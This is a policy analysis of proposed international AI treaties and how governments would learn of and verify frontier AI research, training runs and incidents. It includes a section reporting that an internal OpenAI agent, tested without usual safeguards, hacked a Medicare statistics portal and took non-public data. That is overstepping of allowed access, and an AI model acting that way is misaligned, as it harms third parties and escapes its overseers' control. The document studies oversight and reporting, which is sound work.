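Scher and colleagues answer the objection that governments should not restrict research by citing an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and about half a chip after three to give the same protection. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so by then states would have to register sets of about two to six home computers. Scher and colleagues regard that as wrong even if it were possible.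 They would rather slow the research that drives the trend, which a government cannot do without knowing something about that research.

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for the full agreement does not yet exist, and in an appendix they sketch a more gradual route, which they call hypothetical. The United States and China would first track chips and research at home and make limited declarations. Later they would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems. These would cover each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, and the location and capacity of data centres, but not model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or algorithms. Each government would also notify the other before major training runs above an agreed threshold.

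At that stage Northlake's run could be legal, and the Chinese government would be told about it in advance. This would go much further than the incident channel the two governments agreed on in September 2026, but would fall well short of letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

### Audits first, a pause if necessary

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty that would let advanced AI development continue until an official body finds it too dangerous. Above a compute threshold, the treaty would require audits of models, information security and governance practices. An international network of AI safety institutes, which are mostly government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks became unacceptable. The Existential Risk Observatory, where Scholefield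 and Barten work, would ideally have the treaty cover public and private models, including military ones, and considers American and Chinese membership essential.

An audit can reveal things that a chip register cannot, such as what a model is able to do and how easily someone could steal it. But the developer has to be above the threshold before the audit starts. Scholefield and colleagues found that earlier proposals put their thresholds anywhere from 10<sup>21</sup> operations in Miotti's draft to 10<sup>25</sup> in one by the campaign group PauseAI. A threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> would cover Northlake's main run and leave out its small team, while the threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> in Tolga Bilge's TAISC would cover both. (TAISC would also reserve development above 10<sup>23</sup> for a joint international laboratory and forbid it altogether above 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>.)

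The power to pause depends on tests that are still unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also describe a disagreement over the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, perhaps with a controlled trial of whether it helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide evidence of safety instead.

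The burden of proof would affect how much a developer disclosed. If the institutes had to prove danger, a company that wanted to continue would gain by showing them as little as the audit rules allowed. If the company had to prove safety, disclosing little would weaken its case, though auditors would still have to watch for selective evidence.

### A joint project and its view from inside

States could also build AGI together, as Castel and Castel had suggested. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, includes a draft treaty in plain English. The proposal is modelled on Intelsat, the satellite organisation that governments set up in 1964. The author calls the work unfinished and does not plan to continue it.

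The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could buy in later. The organisation would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and would own the resulting models and intellectual property. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to pass any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as choosing a company or deploying a model, would need two thirds of the votes.

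The treaty does not oblige members to report research. Members promise to train models with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations only if the organisation approves. They also accept oversight to verify that such a model does not gain the ability to automate much of AI research. The accompanying summary is stricter and bans all frontier training outside the project. The treaty's threshold is a thousand times MIRI's ceiling. Northlake's run, at 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, would fall below it, so the company could, without telling anyone, train a model to do an AI researcher's work, which the oversight is meant to prevent.

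Membership would make up for some of this. A founding government would know which company had the contract, what principles the AI had to follow and when the project meant to release it, because it would vote on all three. It might know much less about how the model worked. One contributor to *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* points out that Intelsat shared all its technical information, whereas an AGI project could share only some. In Forethought's design, the founders would each hold an encrypted part of the model's weights. This would protect against theft, but no government could examine the model alone. A late joiner such as China would have a small vote and no part of the weights, so it would have little assurance about what the Americans were building.

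Forethought's treaty gives countries outside the project a reason to be open. They still receive a share of its profits if they have "verifiably" not trained a model above the threshold without permission. To qualify, a state would have to make its data centres checkable, although the treaty does not describe the check.

### One new training method under the three designs

If Northlake's small team finds a way to reach the same ability with a tenth of the compute, a legal run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations could produce a model that used to need 10<sup>25</sup>.

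MIRI's agreement is the only one of the three that expressly requires the method itself to be reported. Restricted research includes work that saves a large amount of compute. If the CTB had classified the team's work as Controlled, Northlake's government would have had to make that work available for review all along. If the work was Banned, the government should have prevented it. If the team discovered the method during permitted work, a report would go to the Research Controls division through the secure channel for accidental discoveries. Northlake could not quietly use the method in a reported run, because inspectors would compare the code with the Whitelist.

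However, the report could do harm, because every party has a representative in the Research Controls division and the CTB must pass everything it receives to the United States and China. A method that makes ASI cheaper to build would reach the two governments best equipped to use it, and perhaps many others. Article VIII forbids parties to share Banned Research, and the text does not explain how that ban fits with the duty to report. A safer report would state how much the method saves without describing the method itself. The Director-General could lower the thresholds on that information alone, but would have to trust Northlake's figure or send a few people to test it.

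The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose imposes duties on development above a compute threshold. Auditors would probably learn of the method when Northlake used it in a run above that threshold. But the method might also reduce the compute needed for next year's model to below the threshold, which would exempt that model from the audit. Scholefield and colleagues recognise that thresholds need regular revision for this reason, and they cite Heim and Koessler's recommendation to revise them as often as every couple of months, though revision would help only if somebody had noticed the improvement.

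Under Forethought's treaty, if Northlake were the project's contractor, the international organisation would own the method and so have a right to it. If Northlake were an outside company, its government would have nothing to disclose as long as Northlake's runs stayed below the threshold of 10<sup>27</sup> operations, which the new method would make easier. The organisation may lower the threshold as algorithms improve, but no member would have to tell it that Northlake's algorithms had improved.

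## Which research would have to be reported

How soon a compute threshold becomes too loose depends on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose that a model able to do much of an AI researcher's work takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train today. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, 10<sup>24</sup> operations will be enough after about 2.1 years, and at 6-fold a year after about 1.3 years. (The time in years is log 10 divided by the log of the yearly factor.)

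The parties would have to keep lowering the threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026), a report from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, concludes that control through compute would probably fail completely once a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model. Even a treaty that counts only training compute therefore needs information about research, at least to determine how far to lower its thresholds.

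### How fast algorithms improve

The usual estimate of how fast compute requirements fall comes from a 2024 comparison by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, which MIRI's researchers round to three.

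Newer estimates tend to be higher. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate of about 6-fold a year for modern models, though it uses 3-fold in its own calculation. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Their estimate of algorithmic progress is higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. The highest figure is in a December 2025 post by the MIRI Technical Governance Team, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

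| Fall in compute per year | Basis | Time for 10<sup>25</sup> to become 10<sup>24</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | Slow end of the 2024 confidence interval | 4 years |
| 2.7-fold | Central 2024 estimate | 2.3 years |
| 6-fold | 2025 estimate for modern models | 1.3 years |
| 60-fold | High estimate for catch-up progress | 7 months |

This spread arises partly because the estimates measure different things. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an ability that some earlier model already had. It matters more if the fear is that a second country or a small group will copy a model known to be dangerous. Falling prices are a poor guide to either rate because they also reflect cheaper hardware and changes in pricing. The price of a fixed level of ability has dropped 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. After adjusting for hardware, *Efficiency vs Capability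 in the Intelligence Explosion* reports a 3.2-fold yearly drop in the cost of running openly released models at a fixed score on a science test.

With estimates this far apart, the parties could not safely lower thresholds on a fixed schedule. To keep a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations equally strict after one year, they would have to cut it to about 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> at the 3-fold rate and to about 1.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> at the 60-fold rate. If they planned for the slower rate and the faster one proved correct, the limit would be 20 times too loose within a year.

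Progress also comes in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) at 2023 levels of compute to the move from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

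Under MIRI's agreement, the receiving body could learn of some improvements by testing models trained with between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations. But testing could reveal an improvement only after a developer had used it in a declared run. A research report could reach the body earlier, if the treaty defined which research to report.

### Three results and four tests

A treaty could define reportable research by the researchers' purpose, the subject, the resources used or the effect on what AI can do. Three published results show how differently these tests would work.

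One example is training from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind people preferred. Much of the early work aimed to make models do what their users want, which is a safety aim, but the training also made models far more useful. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, lists human feedback among the techniques that have produced substantial algorithmic progress after a model's initial training.

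Another comes from interpretability, the study of how a trained model works inside. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a transformer that find an earlier passage resembling the current one and predict that the same thing will follow. The team presented the work as a step towards understanding models well enough to make them safe. Later that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues used a test based on induction heads to identify what an alternative to the transformer lacked, then designed a better alternative, H3.

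The last is FlashAttention, which Dao and colleagues published in 2022. It speeds up a central calculation in transformers by moving less data between parts of a chip's memory. The result is the same, but training takes less time.

A purpose test would require a report when researchers meant to make AI more capable or cheaper. It would cover FlashAttention but not the other two, and it is also easy to evade. Northlake's small team could say, perhaps sincerely, that it wanted cheaper training so that safety researchers could afford more experiments.

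A subject test would list fields such as training methods and model design. Researchers usually know their field when they begin, so they could apply the test early. It would cover research on human feedback, and it would also cover FlashAttention if the list included faster training software. It would cover H3 but miss the research on induction heads. Adding interpretability to the list would close that gap, but it would also make a large part of safety research reportable.

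A resource test is the easiest to check but misses the most research. Barnett examined 36 innovations used in the initial training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two openly released models, and estimated the compute behind the paper that introduced each one. A cap at either the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of them. All the experiments in the original transformer paper together used about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, 250 times less than a single run at MIRI's Monitored Threshold of 10<sup>22</sup>.

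FlashAttention took about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, on hardware equal to fewer than three H100s. Training OpenAI's largest 2022 model from human feedback took about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, half the threshold. Counting chips instead of operations would sometimes help. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, needed hardware equal to about 50 H100s but very few operations.

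Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and later trials at larger scale, so the laboratories actually used more compute. The compute behind new innovations was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median innovation would take 10<sup>24</sup> operations by 2028, excluding innovations that need almost no compute. A resource test might then work better than it would have in the past. But Barnett thinks strict caps could push researchers towards innovations that need less compute.

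An effect test comes closest to what other governments want to know. Miotti's draft uses one in its definition of "algorithmic improvement", which covers savings of data and time as well as compute. The choice of measure strongly affects which research must be reported. FlashAttention made the training of GPT-2 up to three times faster but performs slightly more operations, so a rule that counted only operations would not cover it. Human feedback made OpenAI's models much more helpful but slightly worse on some standard language tests, so a rule based only on those tests could exclude it.

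Researchers also cannot always see an idea's effect in time to report it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that the innovations it tested produced a combined gain of about 8-fold for very small models, while total progress, allowing for larger scale, was about 3,360-fold. A team that tried such an idea on a small model could honestly conclude that it had little to report. Teams could also report ideas that turn out not to matter. According to Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, people in the industry say that many ideas do well in small experiments and then fail at scale.

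| Test | Human feedback | Induction heads | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Missed if the aim was safety | Missed | Covered |
| Subject (training methods, model design) | Covered | Missed | Covered if the list includes training software |
| Resources (a run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations) | Missed | Missed, unless the study trains a large model | Missed |
| Effect on capability | Covered once people had compared the models | Missed until others used the finding | Covered if the rule measures time |

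No single test covers all three. None of the tests would have covered induction heads when they were discovered, which is tolerable if the treaty covers the designers who later use the finding.

### MIRI's definition, clause by clause

MIRI's agreement defines restricted research by both its subject and its effect. Article VIII opens by restricting "only research that would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification", in machine learning or any other approach to AI. A good motive does not exempt the research. The article does not define "materially", and four clauses list what restricted research includes.

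Clause (a) covers better methods for training general-purpose AI, but only if they would "significantly" increase capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the computing resources needed to reach it. The clause doesn't define either term numerically. FlashAttention's speed-up was about threefold in one comparison and 15 per cent in another, so its inventors could have argued that the clause covered it or that it didn't. Whether the clause covers training with human feedback is just as debatable, because a more helpful chatbot is not obviously a step towards superintelligence.

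The drafters' commentary says the prohibition would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train, and it includes advances in how finished models run. Clause (a) is narrower and mentions only training. Finding a much better way to prompt a finished model, or to combine many of its answers, would therefore seem to fall outside the clause, however large the gain.

Clause (b) covers training spread across many locations in ways that would let someone develop ASI outside monitored facilities, and methods "specifically optimized to evade" the compute thresholds. The second category again depends on purpose, although a team trying to save money could produce the same method as one trying to hide.

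Clauses (c) and (d) cover advances in making AI-relevant chips or their components, and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. They protect the tracking of chips from the factory onwards and guard against concealment, because a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide. Unlike clause (a), they set no minimum size for the advance, so even a small improvement in memory chips might count.

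The exemption covers research on specific applications "that does not advance general cognitive capabilities". Its examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks. Another example, scientific discovery, is hard to reconcile with that condition, since an AI that could do research in any science would be close to AGI. A method's first application can also be a poor guide to how general the method is. The Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 tested it mainly on translation, and an official reading their plan might well have exempted it. It would be better to check whether a method still works well in another field, but that again requires results.

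Article VIII contains no exemption for safety research. Article IV allows exceptions that can cover safety evaluations, but these apply only to training runs and do not change which methods are restricted. An interpretability study of an existing model would normally need no exemption, because it neither advances AI towards ASI nor undermines verification. A safety technique that also made models much more capable would still be restricted.

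The September 2025 version was broader. The list in Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It* covers any improvement to the methods used to create frontier models that would raise their capabilities or the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use". It also covers all research into kinds of AI beyond machine learning, with no exemption for applications. Human feedback and FlashAttention would clearly have counted. However, Article II excludes prompting and other methods that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged. The November text would burden ordinary researchers less, but the words "significantly" and "dramatically" would cause many more disputes.

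The ordinary reporting duty applies to Controlled Research, but neither version of the agreement specifies which restricted work is Controlled and which is Banned. The Research Controls division would decide that later, so a laboratory reading the agreement today could not tell what it would have to report.

### The burden on safety research

A duty this uncertain could discourage safety research, which the treaty is supposed to allow time for. Safety researchers often work on the same models as capability researchers and use similar methods. Under Article IX, officials could interview people working in areas "adjacent" to restricted research and monitor their employment. Inspectors could also work permanently inside projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted ones, and a young researcher might reasonably choose another field to avoid this scrutiny.

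Scher expects that criminal penalties would cut the total effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. That reduction is intended for banned work. He gives no figure for safety research, but he warns that badly implemented restrictions could damage research that is meant to stay unrestricted.

A general exemption for safety research would fail, although it would be the simplest remedy. Training on human feedback would have qualified for it. Laboratories would also have a strong incentive to describe capability work as safety work, and the usual measurements could not always distinguish the two. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared scores on safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of models and found that many of the benchmarks largely tracked capability. A team could therefore raise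 its model's safety score by making the model more capable, then claim the exemption.

But the correlation was weak for other benchmarks, so some safety work can be separated from capability work. A treaty could exempt testing a finished model for dangerous abilities, studying its internal workings, and monitoring it in use. The exemption would end once the team used its findings to train a more capable model. The induction-heads study would be exempt, but H3 would have to be reported. The receiving body would lose some early warning, but it would not have to read every interpretability paper.

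Officials could also classify projects before they start. Researchers may already put questions about the boundary to MIRI's Research Controls division, and Scher suggests that high-risk laboratories also register their research plans for review. A laboratory with a favourable ruling would have much less to fear. If restricted work still went ahead, either the reviewers had made a mistake or someone had bypassed the review, and bypassing it would be hard to excuse. In the United States, ethics boards and drug regulators already review research in advance, but slowly. Scher thinks automated review could be much faster, but concedes that the effects of research are inherently difficult to predict. A ruling would therefore have to lapse if the results differed greatly from the plan.

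Reporting projects instead of findings avoids much of that problem. A laboratory would state that it had a team working on cheaper training, how many people and chips the team used, and whether it was training general-purpose models. The laboratory knows all this when the project starts, and it would not have to disclose the method. In the United States, such a notice would probably also interfere less with free speech than a duty to submit papers before publication. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (MIRI Technical Governance Team, 2025) examines the First Amendment among other litigation risks.

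The number of people involved may be manageable, since Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier development. But a treaty could not exempt all small groups, because FlashAttention came largely from a university and half of the innovations Barnett examined needed no more than eight H100s. A one-page form for each team working on training methods or model design would be a modest burden, much lighter than reporting every result.

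The receiving body could not tell from project notices how far to lower its thresholds. "Faster attention on existing chips" would have described FlashAttention accurately without indicating the size of the gain. The duty would therefore also have to cover results. A team that had measured a saving above an agreed factor, such as a halving of training time or compute, would report the figure and the scale at which it had tested the method. The team could still underestimate the gain in a larger model, so it would have to report again if later trials showed a bigger one.

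## How governments would learn what their laboratories are doing

A laboratory would fill in such a form only if national law required it, and Miotti's draft and MIRI's agreement leave most of the details to national legislation. A government without such a law could therefore honestly submit a declaration that omitted most of the work on its territory.

### Where information drops out

Information about a project would pass from its researchers to the company's management, then to a national regulator, then to the ministry that writes the declaration, and finally to the international body. The researchers may not realize that a result matters. Their managers then decide whether it meets the legal definition of reportable work, usually with nobody outside the company to contradict them. The regulator may lack the powers or the engineers to ask further questions, and the ministry may remove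 details as trade or military secrets before sending the declaration.

Reporting from the United States would involve an extra stage, because only the federal government could join a treaty but the reporting laws are state laws. No federal system generally requires companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour when they discover it, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reported in October 2026, although a bill is before Congress. California's officials are allowed but not required to pass companies' incident reports to the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). The other recipients the law lists are the state's legislature, governor and agencies, so it gives officials no express authority to send a report to an international body.

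### What developers must report today

Five sets of rules cover most of the leading developers. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Trigger | Content | Deadline | Unpublished research and internal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A model reaches 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a serious incident occurs, or the Commission requests information | Notice of the model, facts of the incident, or technical documentation | Two weeks for the notice, "without undue delay" for incidents, a set date for requests | Mostly outside the Act until a model reaches the EU market |
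| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident, or an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | A short account of the incident, or a summary of the assessment | 15 days for incidents, every three months or on another agreed schedule for summaries | Covers internal models but not research results |
| New York, RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | Date, description, reasons it qualifies, any link to internal use | 72 hours | Broadly as in California, with academic research exempt |
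| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California, plus a yearly audit | Incident reports and risk summaries | 72 hours for incidents, regular summaries | Covers internal models but not research results |
| China, algorithm and generative AI rules | Launch of a public service that could influence public opinion | Provider, service, type of algorithm, self-assessment | Ten working days after launch for the algorithm filing | Outside the rules if the public in mainland China cannot use the service |

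The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring advance notice. Article 52 gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission once its general-purpose model meets the threshold or the developer knows that it will. Companies plan large training runs months ahead, so this notice can fall due before training begins. Northlake's main run would pass the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about three days.

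Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. A developer that gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The documentation must describe the training methods and the reasons for the main design choices, so a request could reveal the cheaper training method that Northlake's small team was looking for, once Northlake had used it in a model on sale in Europe.

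But the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its preamble treats most purely internal use as outside the market. A company that kept its best model for its own researchers might have no obligations to the Commission. The early notice therefore depends on whether the company intends to sell the model in Europe, which officials cannot observe.

California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including those a company never releases. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use (California Legislature, digest in *Cal SB53 artificial intelligence models large developers*). According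 to PolicyRisk, they do so every three months or on another schedule they give in writing.

If Northlake were a large Californian company, the state might learn from such a summary that the company had an internal model able to do AI research. Northlake would not have to disclose its number of chips, data centre addresses or training methods. It would also write the summary itself, based on its own assessment.

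New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in its final version on 27 March 2026, resembles California's. The main difference is New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists what an incident report must contain, including whether the incident involved internal use. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which may accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. This could eventually let companies use the same reporting form throughout the United States.

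MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the law's exemption for academic research. The exemption matters little in a law about catastrophic accidents, but a treaty with the same exemption would not cover academic advances such as FlashAttention.

The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) explains that large developers will send their internal-use summaries to the state's emergency management agency, and incident reports to both that agency and the Attorney General. Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. An auditor could contradict a company's account, a check that the other two states' laws do not provide. But the audits concern compliance with the Act,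 and Northlake could start and finish a 90-day training run between two of them.

China's rules apply to services offered to the public. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator. During an inspection it must also explain its training data and how the algorithm works. A laboratory that offers nothing to the public in mainland China falls outside the measures. The Chinese government probably learns more through research funding and state ownership, but neither produces a record that a treaty body could check.

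None of these laws would require Northlake's small team to report that it had found a cheaper training method. Their thresholds are also far too high for some of the treaty drafts. MIRI's Monitored Threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> operations is a thousandth of the EU's figure and a ten-thousandth of California's. A government that joined MIRI's agreement would have to find many developers who had never dealt with an AI regulator.

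### Three months to report a breach

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending during a test, without the usual safeguards of a public model. It hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces what happened next through almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

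OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. The company waited another 29 days, until 10 September, to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It attributed this second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, but Altman did not mention the breach. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that Altman had not known about it, though others in the company had.

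The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public. Services Australia's staff saw it almost 36 hours later, confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and rated the impact as low. A briefing for the minister described the breach as having no regulatory implications. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of it until 19 September, nine days after the email and three months after the breach.

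No law clearly obliged OpenAI to tell the Australian government. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged at the inquiry that they could choose whether to notify the authorities. CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial* mentions that Australia requires operators of certain critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. But such a duty falls on the organisation that runs the system, and Services Australia could not report a break-in it had not noticed. Australia's privacy law requires notice of serious breaches of personal information, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed any.

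California's law was already in force, but it probably did not apply either. Its "critical safety incidents" broadly involve death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Reading files on a statistics server fits none of these well. If the breach had counted, the 15-day reporting deadline would have passed by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email, and the report would have gone to an office in California. The EU's definition of a serious incident also depends on grave harm, such as serious damage to health or property. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect.

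HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent's access itself broke no current law. But the police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so no court or prosecutor has tested that conclusion.

A strict deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. Deadlines normally run from discovery, so a 72-hour rule would have brought the email forward to about 15 August but would not have shortened the first 54 days. To shorten that period, a law would have to make companies monitor their agents closely enough to notice a break-in, because a state that relies on companies' reports can learn only what the companies themselves know. OpenAI's search for similar cases covers around 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's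 *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon agreed at the hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

The Australian government also had reasons for discretion. While it was investigating, the Services Australia official in charge of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides agreed. That was reasonable while the portal might still have been vulnerable. But a government that wants to control news of a small breach may be even slower to report a large one to an international body.

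Australia now plans a reporting law. The government commissioned a rapid review of the OpenAI Medicare breach, and in November it accepted all 18 recommendations without releasing the review. The recommendation on reporting, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only to "consider" a mandatory, time-bound duty. In a separate announcement the same day, the government went further and committed to legislate for rapid notification of incidents, independent evaluation of models and security controls during development. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), there is still no draft law, no threshold for deciding which companies it would cover and no starting date. The government intends to introduce the bill in 2027, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting,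 create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

### What a treaty would have to add

The largest change would be to make companies report earlier. Present laws mostly require reports only once a company releases a model or something goes wrong, whereas a treaty on dangerous research would need companies to report projects and training runs before they start. The United States briefly had such a rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to make companies report ongoing or planned training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, how they protected the models' weights, and the results of safety tests. Owners of large computing clusters had to report their location and capacity. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

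The duty on cluster owners to report large customers would be worth reviving in any treaty, because it gives a government two accounts of the same work. When Northlake rented 50,000 chips in a second city, the cluster's owner knew about the rental too. If the owner also had to report it, Northlake could not hide the second run from the ministry by leaving it off a form.

Governments would need a single office to receive the reports and a legal right to pass them on. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to designate a national authority for this purpose. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission may exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries that have agreed to protect it, but the relevant article does not mention international organisations. Unless such laws are amended to allow it, an official who forwarded a company's report to the international body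 could be breaking the law at home.

The deadlines at each stage would have to fit together. MIRI's agreement allows five days for clarifying a suspected breach, which would have run out before Services Australia had briefed the minister. A short first notice, with details to follow, would help. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had learned to inform those affected even when its information was incomplete.

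Companies also need a reason to report things that make them look bad. Australia's review recommended exploring protections for those who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, but Piper Alderman noted that the government's announcement did not cover limits on how officials could use what a company disclosed. A company that expects its report to be used against it will take longer to establish the facts and will define "incident" as narrowly as its lawyers allow. Complete immunity would go too far, because a company could then escape liability for a reckless experiment by reporting it promptly.

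Governments would depend less on what companies choose to report if outside experts worked inside the laboratories. An Australian parliamentary committee recommended this in October, along with early access to new models for the security agencies as a condition of training in the country, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Such experts could see a project before it caused an incident. But Australia can impose conditions only on companies that want to train or sell models there, and the agent that entered the Medicare portal belonged to a company based in San Francisco. A treaty should therefore require reports from the state where a company is based and from any state where it trains models or causes an incident, so that the receiving body can compare them.

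Military and government laboratories would need their own rules. The EU's AI Act excludes AI that serves only military, defence or national security purposes. China's measures cover services to the public, which a secret laboratory does not offer. American states generally cannot regulate federal agencies, and a threshold based on revenue makes little sense for a publicly funded laboratory. Secrecy rules may also forbid companies working for a defence ministry to tell a civilian regulator about the contract.

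Nuclear safeguards are a partial model. The IAEA's Additional Protocol requires states to declare certain research on the nuclear fuel cycle that they fund, authorise or control. For some of the most sensitive private research, states need only make every reasonable effort to provide the information. An AI treaty could copy the requirement for research that states fund, authorise or control, which would cover military laboratories and their contractors. The reasonable-effort standard would be too weak for AI because private companies do most of the advanced work.

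A government that orders its defence ministry to report also needs a way to check the ministry's answer. The office that prepares the declaration may not know that a secret programme exists, and a civilian regulator usually has no right to enter a military site. The treaty would have to require each government to give at least one official outside the defence ministry clearance to see classified AI projects, the right to inspect their computers and budgets, and a personal duty to sign the declaration.

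## Checking declarations while protecting secrets

After an official signs a declaration, inspectors have to test it, and much of it will concern computing work that has already finished. A data centre looks the same a month after a training run whether the run used 10<sup>23</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Inspectors therefore depend on records from the time of the run, and the company or state that keeps those records may have a reason to falsify them.

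### From snapshots to six layers

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips keep some of these records. (Chinchilla was a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) Software built into each chip, called firmware, would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory for an inspector to retrieve later. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to prove how they produced those weights. Governments would also monitor the chip supply chain to stop anyone from amassing a large stock of untracked chips. The scheme would not apply to consumer computers, and it would keep developers' models, data and training settings confidential.

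Snapshots would make a false declaration risky. If Northlake claimed that a group of chips had spent March running a chatbot, a snapshot from 12 March showing half-trained weights would contradict it. But this works only if the owner can't tamper with the firmware or avoid installing it. Scher and colleagues point out that owners could skip the firmware update if nobody knew where their chips were.

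Later work relies less on any single device. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle establish compliance alone. One layer uses security features inside the chips. Two use devices outside the chips. Network taps intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence services.

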